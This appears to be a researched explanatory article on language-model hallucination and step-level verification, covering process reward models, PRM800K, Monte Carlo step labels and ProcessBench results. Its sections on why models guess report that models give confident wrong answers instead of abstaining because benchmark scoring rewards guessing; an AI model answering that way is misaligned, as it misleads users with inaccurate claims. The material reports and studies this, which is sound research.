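# Process supervision and step-by-step verification against hallucination in language models: how they work, what they cost and how they depend on the quality of feedback

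## What counts as hallucination and where a check can be placed

A large language model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of a vast body of text and answers a prompt by producing more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are often right, but some contain false statements or faulty arguments, written as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Since about 2022, some researchers have tried to catch them by checking the parts of an answer, such as each line of a calculation or each fact in a biography, instead of only its conclusion. This work includes process supervision, which means giving feedback on every step of a model's reasoning, and several ways of verifying an answer while the model writes it or afterward.

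### Three errors under one name

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

A model can also make a statement that a supplied text does not support. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, call this a faithfulness hallucination and distinguish it from a factual one. For example, if a user pastes in a contract with no signing date and asks for a summary, a summary that gives a signing date is unfaithful to the contract even if the date is correct.

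A reasoning step can also fail to follow from what came before. In "All the March invoices are paid, this invoice is paid, so it is from March", every statement may be true, but the inference is still invalid. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) counts logical mistakes as hallucinations because "a single logical error is enough to derail a much larger solution."

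These categories overlap. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, which is false and also contradicts the text in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues use the common term "intrinsic" for contradictions of the prompt and "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data or the outside world. The distinctions still matter for reading results, because a gain on one kind of error is weak evidence about the others. Lightman and colleagues worked on competition mathematics. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) tested only directly stated factual errors and lists incorrect reasoning steps among the forms of hallucination it did not address.

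### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace factual hallucination to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a valid statement with a task that looks easier: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any pretrained model can do this second task after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. If it classifies badly, it must also write badly:

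$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot (\text{error rate when classifying}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration, expected to be small after pretraining. Birthdays are a bad case for the model. Nothing about a person predicts the date, so classification is close to a coin toss for anyone missing from the training text. |V|/|E| is also tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Under a related bound, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound already assumes clean training data, so cleaning the data would not help.

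A pretrained model would make no errors if it always replied "I don't know", but later training does not push models towards that reply. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are graded. Most benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

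They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, each error loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

### How often it happens now

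Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a fair test case, since Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models in overall ability. The same firm, an independent tester, runs a benchmark of factual recall. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026, the model at its highest setting answered 79% of questions correctly, with a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Put differently, on the 21% of questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. (Rounding in the published figures leaves room for anything from 51% to 63%.)

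The benchmark reports that second figure as its hallucination rate. It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and is a poor measure of how much the model knows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, far below that of Fable 5.2.

A model can also become more knowledgeable and guess more at the same time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.2% correct, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. The percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was about 43 points for both models. Anthropic reported the same pattern in its September 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which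 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. These results are roughly what we would expect if training rewards guessing, though none of them tests that explanation directly.

### The vocabulary of checking

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a school algebra problem that can also be used to define the terms. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14.

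| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning a model writes out before its final answer | Everything from "call the numerator x" up to the answer |
| Step | One unit of written reasoning, usually a line or a sentence, that can be judged separately | "So 5x = 6x − 14" |
| Generator | The model that writes the answer | The model that produced those lines |
| Verifier | Whatever judges an answer or a step: a trained model, a prompted model, a program or a person | A program that puts 14 back into the fraction and gets 14/35, which is 2/5 |
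| Outcome supervision | Feedback on the final result only | "14 is right" |
| Process supervision | Feedback on each step of the reasoning | "Lines 1 and 2 are right, line 3 is wrong" |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | A model trained to score a whole solution by whether its result is right | 0.9 for the entire solution |
| Process reward model (PRM) | A model trained to score each step | 0.99, 0.97 and 0.12 for three lines |
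| Best-of-N | Drawing N answers and submitting the one the verifier scores highest | Of five solutions, submit the one that scored 0.9 |
| Majority voting, or self-consistency | Drawing several answers and submitting the most frequent | The answers are 7, 14, 7, 7 and 14, so submit 7 |
| Test-time compute | The computation spent each time the model answers | Five solutions cost about five times as much as one |

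The majority-voting example was chosen to show how voting can fail. A solver who forgets to double the 7 writes 5x = 6x − 7 and gets x = 7. If three of five solutions make this mistake, the vote returns 7, but a good verifier could still pick one of the two correct solutions.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses "verifier model" as another name for a reward model, which is narrower than the meaning in the table. Any verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers or steps that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right ones that it rejects.

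Outcome supervision takes little effort when a program can check the final answer, but it treats every step in a solution alike. Suppose a solver miswrites the denominator as 3x + 7, arrives at x = −14, and then drops the minus sign. The final answer, 14, is correct, so outcome supervision rewards both mistakes along with the correct steps.

This is not rare. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) split 1,000 solutions by the small open model Qwen3-8B into steps and had each step judged separately. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. Feedback on the outcome alone would also have penalised many correct steps, since 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer were right. The exact percentages depend on the quality of the judging and on how the solutions were split, but the judging would have to be very poor to account for all of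 these mismatches.

### Why early errors matter

If each step of a chain is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. A model that errs on one step in fifty (p = 0.98) would therefore produce a flawless 20-step chain about 67% of the time. That share falls to 36% at 50 steps and 13% at 100. For 90% of 20-step chains to be flawless, the per-step error rate would have to be about half a percent.

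Unlike in this model, errors in real chains are not independent. They cluster on hard problems, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If half of all problems have perfect steps and the other half have steps that are right 96% of the time, the average step accuracy is still 98%, but 72% of 20-step chains are free of errors. Within a single answer, one error also tends to lead to others. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Let's reward step by step*, describe "a cascade of errors" in multi-step reasoning, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that models tend to repeat a hallucination that is already in their context.

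The formula also does not fit models that can detect and repair their own errors. A model may write a wrong line, detect two lines later that the numbers do not add up, and go back. If it repaired half of its errors before they did any damage, the effective error rate in the example would drop from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of a sound 20-step chain would rise from 67% to 82%. The calculation is best read as describing the case where neither the model nor anyone else checks the steps.

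Finally, a bad step doesn't always lead to a bad answer. Nie and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, questions about news articles, and used a larger model to judge whether each sentence of its reasoning was faithful to the article. Only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unfaithful sentences, yet 67.4% of its final answers were faithful. Some of the unfaithful sentences were padding, but even among the sentences that mattered most for the answer, only 39.1% of chains had no unfaithful ones.

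The researchers then showed that the hidden errors could cause further errors. They took cases where the answer was right but the reasoning unfaithful, and had another model write new questions based on the unfaithful sentences. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. The figure is high by design, because for each case the researchers kept whichever of five candidate questions caused the most errors. Still, it suggests that a model can answer one question correctly despite a misreading that leads it to answer another unfaithfully.

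### Where the check goes

The three methods place their checks at different moments, which limits what each check can achieve.

| Work | Errors it targets | When the check happens | What can change as a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightman and colleagues | Faulty steps in mathematics | After complete solutions exist | Which solution to submit |
| Ma and colleagues | Faulty steps in mathematics and code | Between steps, during the writing | The next step |
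| Dhuliawala and colleagues | False factual claims | After a complete draft exists | The claims in the draft |

None of the three targets statements that a supplied text does not support, although Nie and colleagues apply step-level checks to that problem.

A check between steps can stop an error before later steps depend on it, and the compounding calculation suggests that checking helps most there. However, the verifier has to judge each step without access to the steps that follow. The order of claims matters less in a biography. A wrong birthplace usually doesn't make the rest of the text wrong, so a check can go through the claims in a finished draft one at a time and correct or remove the false ones.

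A check on finished solutions can evaluate the whole argument, but when it is used only to choose among them, it cannot correct their errors. If all N solutions reach a wrong answer, even a perfect verifier cannot select a correct one.

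## Training a model to grade each reasoning step

Training a verifier to choose sound solutions from a set of finished ones takes more human work with step labels than with final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI lab DeepMind tested what benefit the extra work brings. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

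The researchers first trained the same language model in two ways. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, then trained on the ones that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it trained on full solutions written by people. Each version then answered the test questions by majority vote over 96 attempts. The final answers were about equally accurate, with 23.5% wrong under outcome supervision and 22.3% under process supervision.

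The two versions differed more in their reasoning. Human raters read 200 solutions with correct answers from each version and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-supervised model's solutions, against 11.4% of the process-supervised model's. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-supervised model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

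These two percentages are rough. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters object, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one objection is enough. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Process supervision has the lower rate either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two verifiers, an ORM and a PRM, and used them to weight the 96 votes of the process-supervised model. Training the verifier on step labels made little difference. Final-answer error fell to 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell to 4.4% and 3.5%. Although the ORM was trained on final-answer labels and saw no human step labels, its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%). The researchers suspect that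 a model learns to recognise a sound step more easily than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps can more often lead to a good result.

### Collecting the labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison of verifiers with a stronger model (GPT-4, before its chatbot training), harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The researchers first trained the generator to put each step on its own line. Human labellers then read its solutions and gave each step one of three labels:

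- positive, if the step is correct and makes progress towards the solution
- neutral, if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress
- negative, for everything else

The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat borderline steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the data, interprets neutral steps as free of errors but not optimal.

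In one solution in the dataset, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two lines state the goal and a plan, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third line wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked it negative and stopped there, leaving the remaining 13 lines unlabelled. Each of those lines is either true or follows validly from the mistake, and they lead to the answer 320,000 instead of the correct 40,000.

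The lines after the error would be hard to label. For example, the solution later takes the lowest power of each shared prime and gets 2⁹ · 5⁴, which follows from the earlier lines but is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of single steps ill-defined after an error, and instead labels all the steps up to a given point as a unit. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise treats the training task as predicting where the first wrong step occurs.

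Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, it kept the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location. Second, it limited the work of labeling. A person with no answer key has to look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right, so noting where it is takes little extra work. This second reason is weak for MATH, where a program can check the answers with almost no effort, but it matters for fields without checkable answers.

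The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is nearly 50 times as many solutions as the 1,560 used to train the PRM of Uesato and colleagues.

The researchers mostly showed labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, ones that scored highly with the current PRM but reached a wrong final answer, because labelling obvious errors does little to improve a verifier. Unless the answer checker was at fault, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct final answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

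"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that labelling convincing wrong solutions is 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. The estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers' best process reward model (PRM) replaced the human labellers. A small model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the researchers filled 80% of each training set with the most convincing wrong ones. When they also retrained the small model along the way, as they had done with the real PRM, training became unstable and the results were no better. The 2.6 figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much the method saved in the actual labelling.

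To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, which leaves room for a good deal of error. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 known problems into each round and dropped labellers whose labelling quality fell too far. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method.

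### From step labels to one score

The PRM is itself a language model, fine-tuned from GPT-4. It reads a problem and a solution, and at the end of each step it predicts the label as if it were the next word. For a solution with steps s₁ to s_T and human labels y₁ to y_T, training maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

A single pass over a finished solution therefore yields a probability for every step. To compare solutions, though, the PRM has to give each one a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities:

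$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Here pₜ is the probability that step t is positive or neutral. Steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give a score of 0.94, while steps at 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99 give 0.59. The score is meant to be the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Since labelling stops at the first mistake, the PRM mostly learns how likely a step is to be right when all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities does not require errors to be independent.

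The main alternative is to take the lowest step probability. The two rules agree on short solutions like those above, but they treat long ones very differently:

| Step probabilities | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Thirty steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Under the product rule, a solution with thirty steps, none seriously doubtful, can score below one with three steps, one of them very doubtful. Some penalty for length makes sense, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. But if a PRM seldom gives even a trivial line more than 0.98, the product also penalises solutions that show more of their working. The minimum ignores how many doubtful steps there are. It ranks five steps at 0.61 above a solution with a single step at 0.60, although the product of the five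 is only 0.08.

The choice hardly affected accuracy. Lightman and colleagues tested each rule twice, counting neutral steps first as good and then as bad, and the four results ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems in 500.

The choice of rule can still affect which reasoning a user sees. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the T-th root of the product for a solution with T steps. If a solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third without changing the other scores raises the product by 43% and the geometric mean by only 5%, even if the argument needed that step. Zheng took sets of 32 solutions and replaced one in each set with a copy of another that had a step removed. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this edit changed the product's choice more often than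 the geometric mean's in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The effect was much smaller for a recent PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team. With that PRM and unedited solutions to 500 MATH problems, the product led to 372 correct answers and the geometric mean to 369.

### How much better it chose

For the main test, the generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept out of training. The ORM and the PRM each picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The researchers also tested both models on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from recent AMC mathematics contests.

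| Test | Solutions per problem | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (500 problems) | 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 100 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 100 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 100 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exam questions (234) | 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

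On MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by 29 problems. It led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. Adding samples gives a verifier more correct solutions to find, but also more wrong ones that happen to score well. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as samples were added, while the PRM's did not.

The PRM also found correct answers that were too rare to win a vote. The generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 in only about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two in 1,860, but the PRM gave its top score to a correct solution. The researchers chose this example because it was impressive, and they also published failures. In one, Alice and Bob each start with a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back to hers. The generator counted five outcomes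 out of 30 that restore the bags' original contents, and gave the probability as 1/6. The PRM missed the mistake, which was to overlook that Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. The correct answer is 1/3.

The exams are a useful check because they came out after OpenAI had compiled the generator's pretraining data. The PRM came first on all four sets of questions. The ORM did worse than plain voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting came from the AMC contests.

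### Was it the step labels?

The main test does not settle this, because the two verifiers learned from different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and consisted of random solutions. The researchers selected the PRM's solutions to expose its weaknesses. They could not simply train the ORM on the same solutions, because so many were wrong.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation. They trained every verifier on the same solutions, using one of three kinds of label. Some verifiers received step labels up to the first mistake. Others received one label per solution, which was positive only if every step was right. Their best PRM, rather than human labellers, supplied both kinds. The rest received labels based only on whether a program marked the final answer correct.

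Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the PRM came second, well ahead of checking final answers. Checking final answers did worse because the program marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. The same PRM judged the same steps to produce both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, but the step labels did better because they also showed where the first mistake was.

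The researchers explain this advantage by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long attempt caused it to succeed or fail. From the solution about 20! and 200,000, a PRM learns directly that the third line was wrong, while an ORM learns only that the 16 lines led to a wrong answer and needs many other solutions to trace the error to that line.

The difference should be largest on hard problems, where most solutions fail. If 95% of attempts at a problem are wrong, learning that another attempt is wrong provides about 0.07 bits of information, while learning which of 16 equally likely lines contains the first mistake provides four bits. The calculation is idealised, but it shows why outcome labels can be nearly useless on the problems where a verifier has the most to learn.

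Uesato and colleagues may have found so little difference between their two verifiers partly because they used grade-school problems, on which an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) seems able to learn which steps are sound without step labels. Lightman and colleagues put more weight on the amount of data. In their small-scale results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when the amounts were equal. Comparing the two studies doesn't separate these explanations, because the second changed both the difficulty of the problems and the number of labels.

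### How far the result reaches

Methods that make AI systems safer sometimes make them less capable. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax and worry that it will discourage developers from using such methods. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" because it performs better and is also safer, since it rewards reasoning that people have approved rather than whatever produces the right result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, qualifies the claim with "at least in the math domain".

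Even within mathematics, the experiments show only that a PRM is better at selecting solutions with correct final answers. They do not measure safety, or even whether the selected solutions contain fewer bad steps. The researchers also did not train the generator on the PRM's scores, so the study did not make it more inclined to reason in approved ways. The experiments therefore leave open whether a model trained on step feedback would be safer and more capable.

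Contamination is a smaller concern. People discuss MATH problems online, and some probably ended up in the training data despite the researchers' filters. This could have raised all the scores, but it should have had little effect on the ranking of the methods, because the same generator wrote the solutions for each one. The results on the fresh exam questions support this.

The scores are now out of date. By January 2025, a small open model from the Qwen team could get 87.1% on MATH and 96.7% on GSM8K by majority vote over eight attempts, and neither benchmark is much use any more for telling leading models apart.

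Better generators also make it harder for a verifier to help. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a small PRM on PRM800K and had it choose among eight solutions from that Qwen model. It averaged 64.9% across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 66.2% for majority voting, while a perfect verifier would have reached 74.7%. Good step labels therefore do not guarantee a verifier that beats voting. But this PRM was far smaller than OpenAI's and had learned from GPT-4's mistakes rather than Qwen's, and either difference could explain the poor result.

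The same PRM did much better at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. It scored 56.5, while the best PRM trained on any of three larger, automatically labelled datasets scored 46.5. The score is an average that is high only if a model does well on both flawed and sound solutions. On the MATH portion, the PRM accepted 90.1% of the sound solutions but located the first mistake in only 48.0% of the flawed ones. Step labels still seem to matter most for this task, since the best overall ProcessBench result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again came from a PRM with large-scale step supervision.

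## Getting step labels without human graders

The human labels in PRM800K cover only one generator's solutions to one collection of problems. A team that wants a PRM for another generator or subject would have to pay for new human labels. Many teams have instead produced step labels automatically, using only problems with known answers.

### Counting the continuations that succeed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a widely copied method called Math-Shepherd in *Verify and Reinforce LLMs Step-by-step without Human Annotations*. To label a step, they give the problem and the solution up to that step to a language model, called the completer, which finishes the solution several times. A program then counts how many of the finished solutions reach the known answer. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an estimate from random samples.

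If K of N continuations reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. Hard and soft labels gave about equally good verifiers, so they trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience.

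To check the labels, they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations. Accuracy fell as the number of continuations grew, even though a larger sample usually gives a better estimate.

The definition of the hard label explains it. Suppose each continuation from a step has a chance q of reaching the right answer. All N of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and only then does the step get a 0. For two steps with q = 10%, one correct and one wrong, the chance of a false label is:

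| Error | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct step gets a 0 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| The wrong step gets a 1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |

Extra continuations make a correct step more likely to be labeled correctly and a wrong step less likely to be, by exactly the same amount. On easy problems like those in GSM8K, completers rarely fail from a correct step, so extra continuations mostly lead to more wrong steps being labeled correct.

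Solutions from earlier experiments illustrate both errors. Uesato and colleagues found the line "there are 2 days in a day" in a solution about face masks. The line is false, but it would probably pass, because a completer that then multiplies six by two still gets the correct answer, 12. A correct step can also be marked wrong. The generator of Lightman and colleagues simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in about 0.1% of attempts. A correct first line that left those odds unchanged would get a hard label of 0 more than 99% of the time.

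Soft labels don't solve this. With unlimited continuations, the soft labels of both steps in the table would settle at 0.1, although only one step is correct. The method estimates the chance that a particular completer will finish correctly, not whether the step is true. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a "value model", which predicts future success. Monte Carlo labels train a value model, and they also depend on the completer, since a stronger one recovers from more mistakes and gets stuck less often.

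The labels also take a lot of computation. For a wrong solution with 16 lines, eight continuations per line add up to 128. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, *OmegaPRM*, that avoids most of this computation by using binary search to find the first mistake. It tests continuations from the middle of the solution, moves to the later half if some succeed and to the earlier half if none do, and repeats. At eight continuations per test, 16 lines would need about 32. The search reduces the computation but does not remove the errors in the labels.

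### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these errors matter. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by asking a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels, plus one on the original Math-Shepherd data and one on PRM800K. They then tested all four PRMs on finding the first mistake in a solution (ProcessBench) and on choosing among eight solutions (best-of-8).

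| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, GSM8K part | ProcessBench, OlympiadBench part | ProcessBench, average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

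The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels did better than the judge's labels on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems, where the PRM trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. The arithmetic above would predict this, since completers often fail on hard problems even from correct steps, which trains the PRM to reject good work. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data had the opposite fault. It accepted 93.8% of the sound olympiad solutions but found the first mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

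In the best-of-8 test, the order of the last three rows is reversed. The differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting (66.2%), so the reversal may be partly noise. But it is also plausible, because best-of-8 tests how well a verifier predicts a correct final answer, which is roughly what Monte Carlo labels measure. It does not test whether the verifier notices a bad step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. This may also be why Wang and colleagues, who also tested selection, found their labels better than PRM800K. Their own explanation was that PRM800K is smaller and contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they used.

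Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on this data was far better at finding mistakes than the Monte Carlo PRM and about as good as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter therefore made training more efficient, but both methods still had to label every solution first.

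In a larger experiment, which started with three million samples, hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. A likely reason is that a soft label of 0.25 still marks a step as doubtful even after the judge has accepted the step.

### How well verifiers find the first mistake

The benchmark in these comparisons, *ProcessBench* (2024), contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the earliest error, if there was one. The errors can be mathematical, logical or conceptual, or a missing condition or justification. If a verifier finds the exact location of the first error in a share a of the flawed solutions and accepts a share b of the sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean:

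$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The Math-Shepherd PRM scores 7.4% and 93.8% on olympiad problems. The average of the two is 50.6%, but their harmonic mean is 13.7%, and a verifier that accepts everything would have a harmonic mean of zero.

When ProcessBench came out, PRMs often did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They had particular trouble with problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published a newer comparison in September 2026:

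| Verifier | Training as a verifier | ProcessBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | None, only a prompt | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, only a prompt | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, only a prompt | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and model-judge labels | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Monte Carlo labels and another model's written reasoning | 77.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Human labels and another model's written reasoning | 59.1 |
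| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 |

The highest score went to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and other leading models of late 2026, so it probably understates what a prompted model can now do. It also mixes models of very different sizes. Zhang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter PRM using their agreement filter, but its lead over the PRM800K model is partly due to having ten times as many parameters.

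High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Mathematical experts, most with graduate training, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without proper justification. The question was open-ended, such as a request for a proof, in 78.5% of the samples. Monte Carlo labelling cannot handle these questions because it needs a final answer that a program can check.

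On the same task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7, although it had written some of the solutions. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. These results are from October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. When GPT-4.1 had to judge every step, for example, the mean of its accuracies on correct and wrong steps was 56.2% and their harmonic mean was 24.7%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the wrong ones.

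### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A generative PRM writes an analysis of the steps before it judges them. Researchers had large reasoning models write the analyses used to train ThinkPRM and GenPRM, then filtered them using human step labels for ThinkPRM and Monte Carlo estimates for GenPRM.

It is unclear from the scores in the table whether writing out reasoning helps. GenPRM roughly matched a standard PRM more than twice its size, but ThinkPRM scored below Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model that reached 63.8 with only a prompt and no training as a verifier. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct for labels alone, and its score dropped to 47.5. The reasoning therefore helps, though it makes each check much longer.

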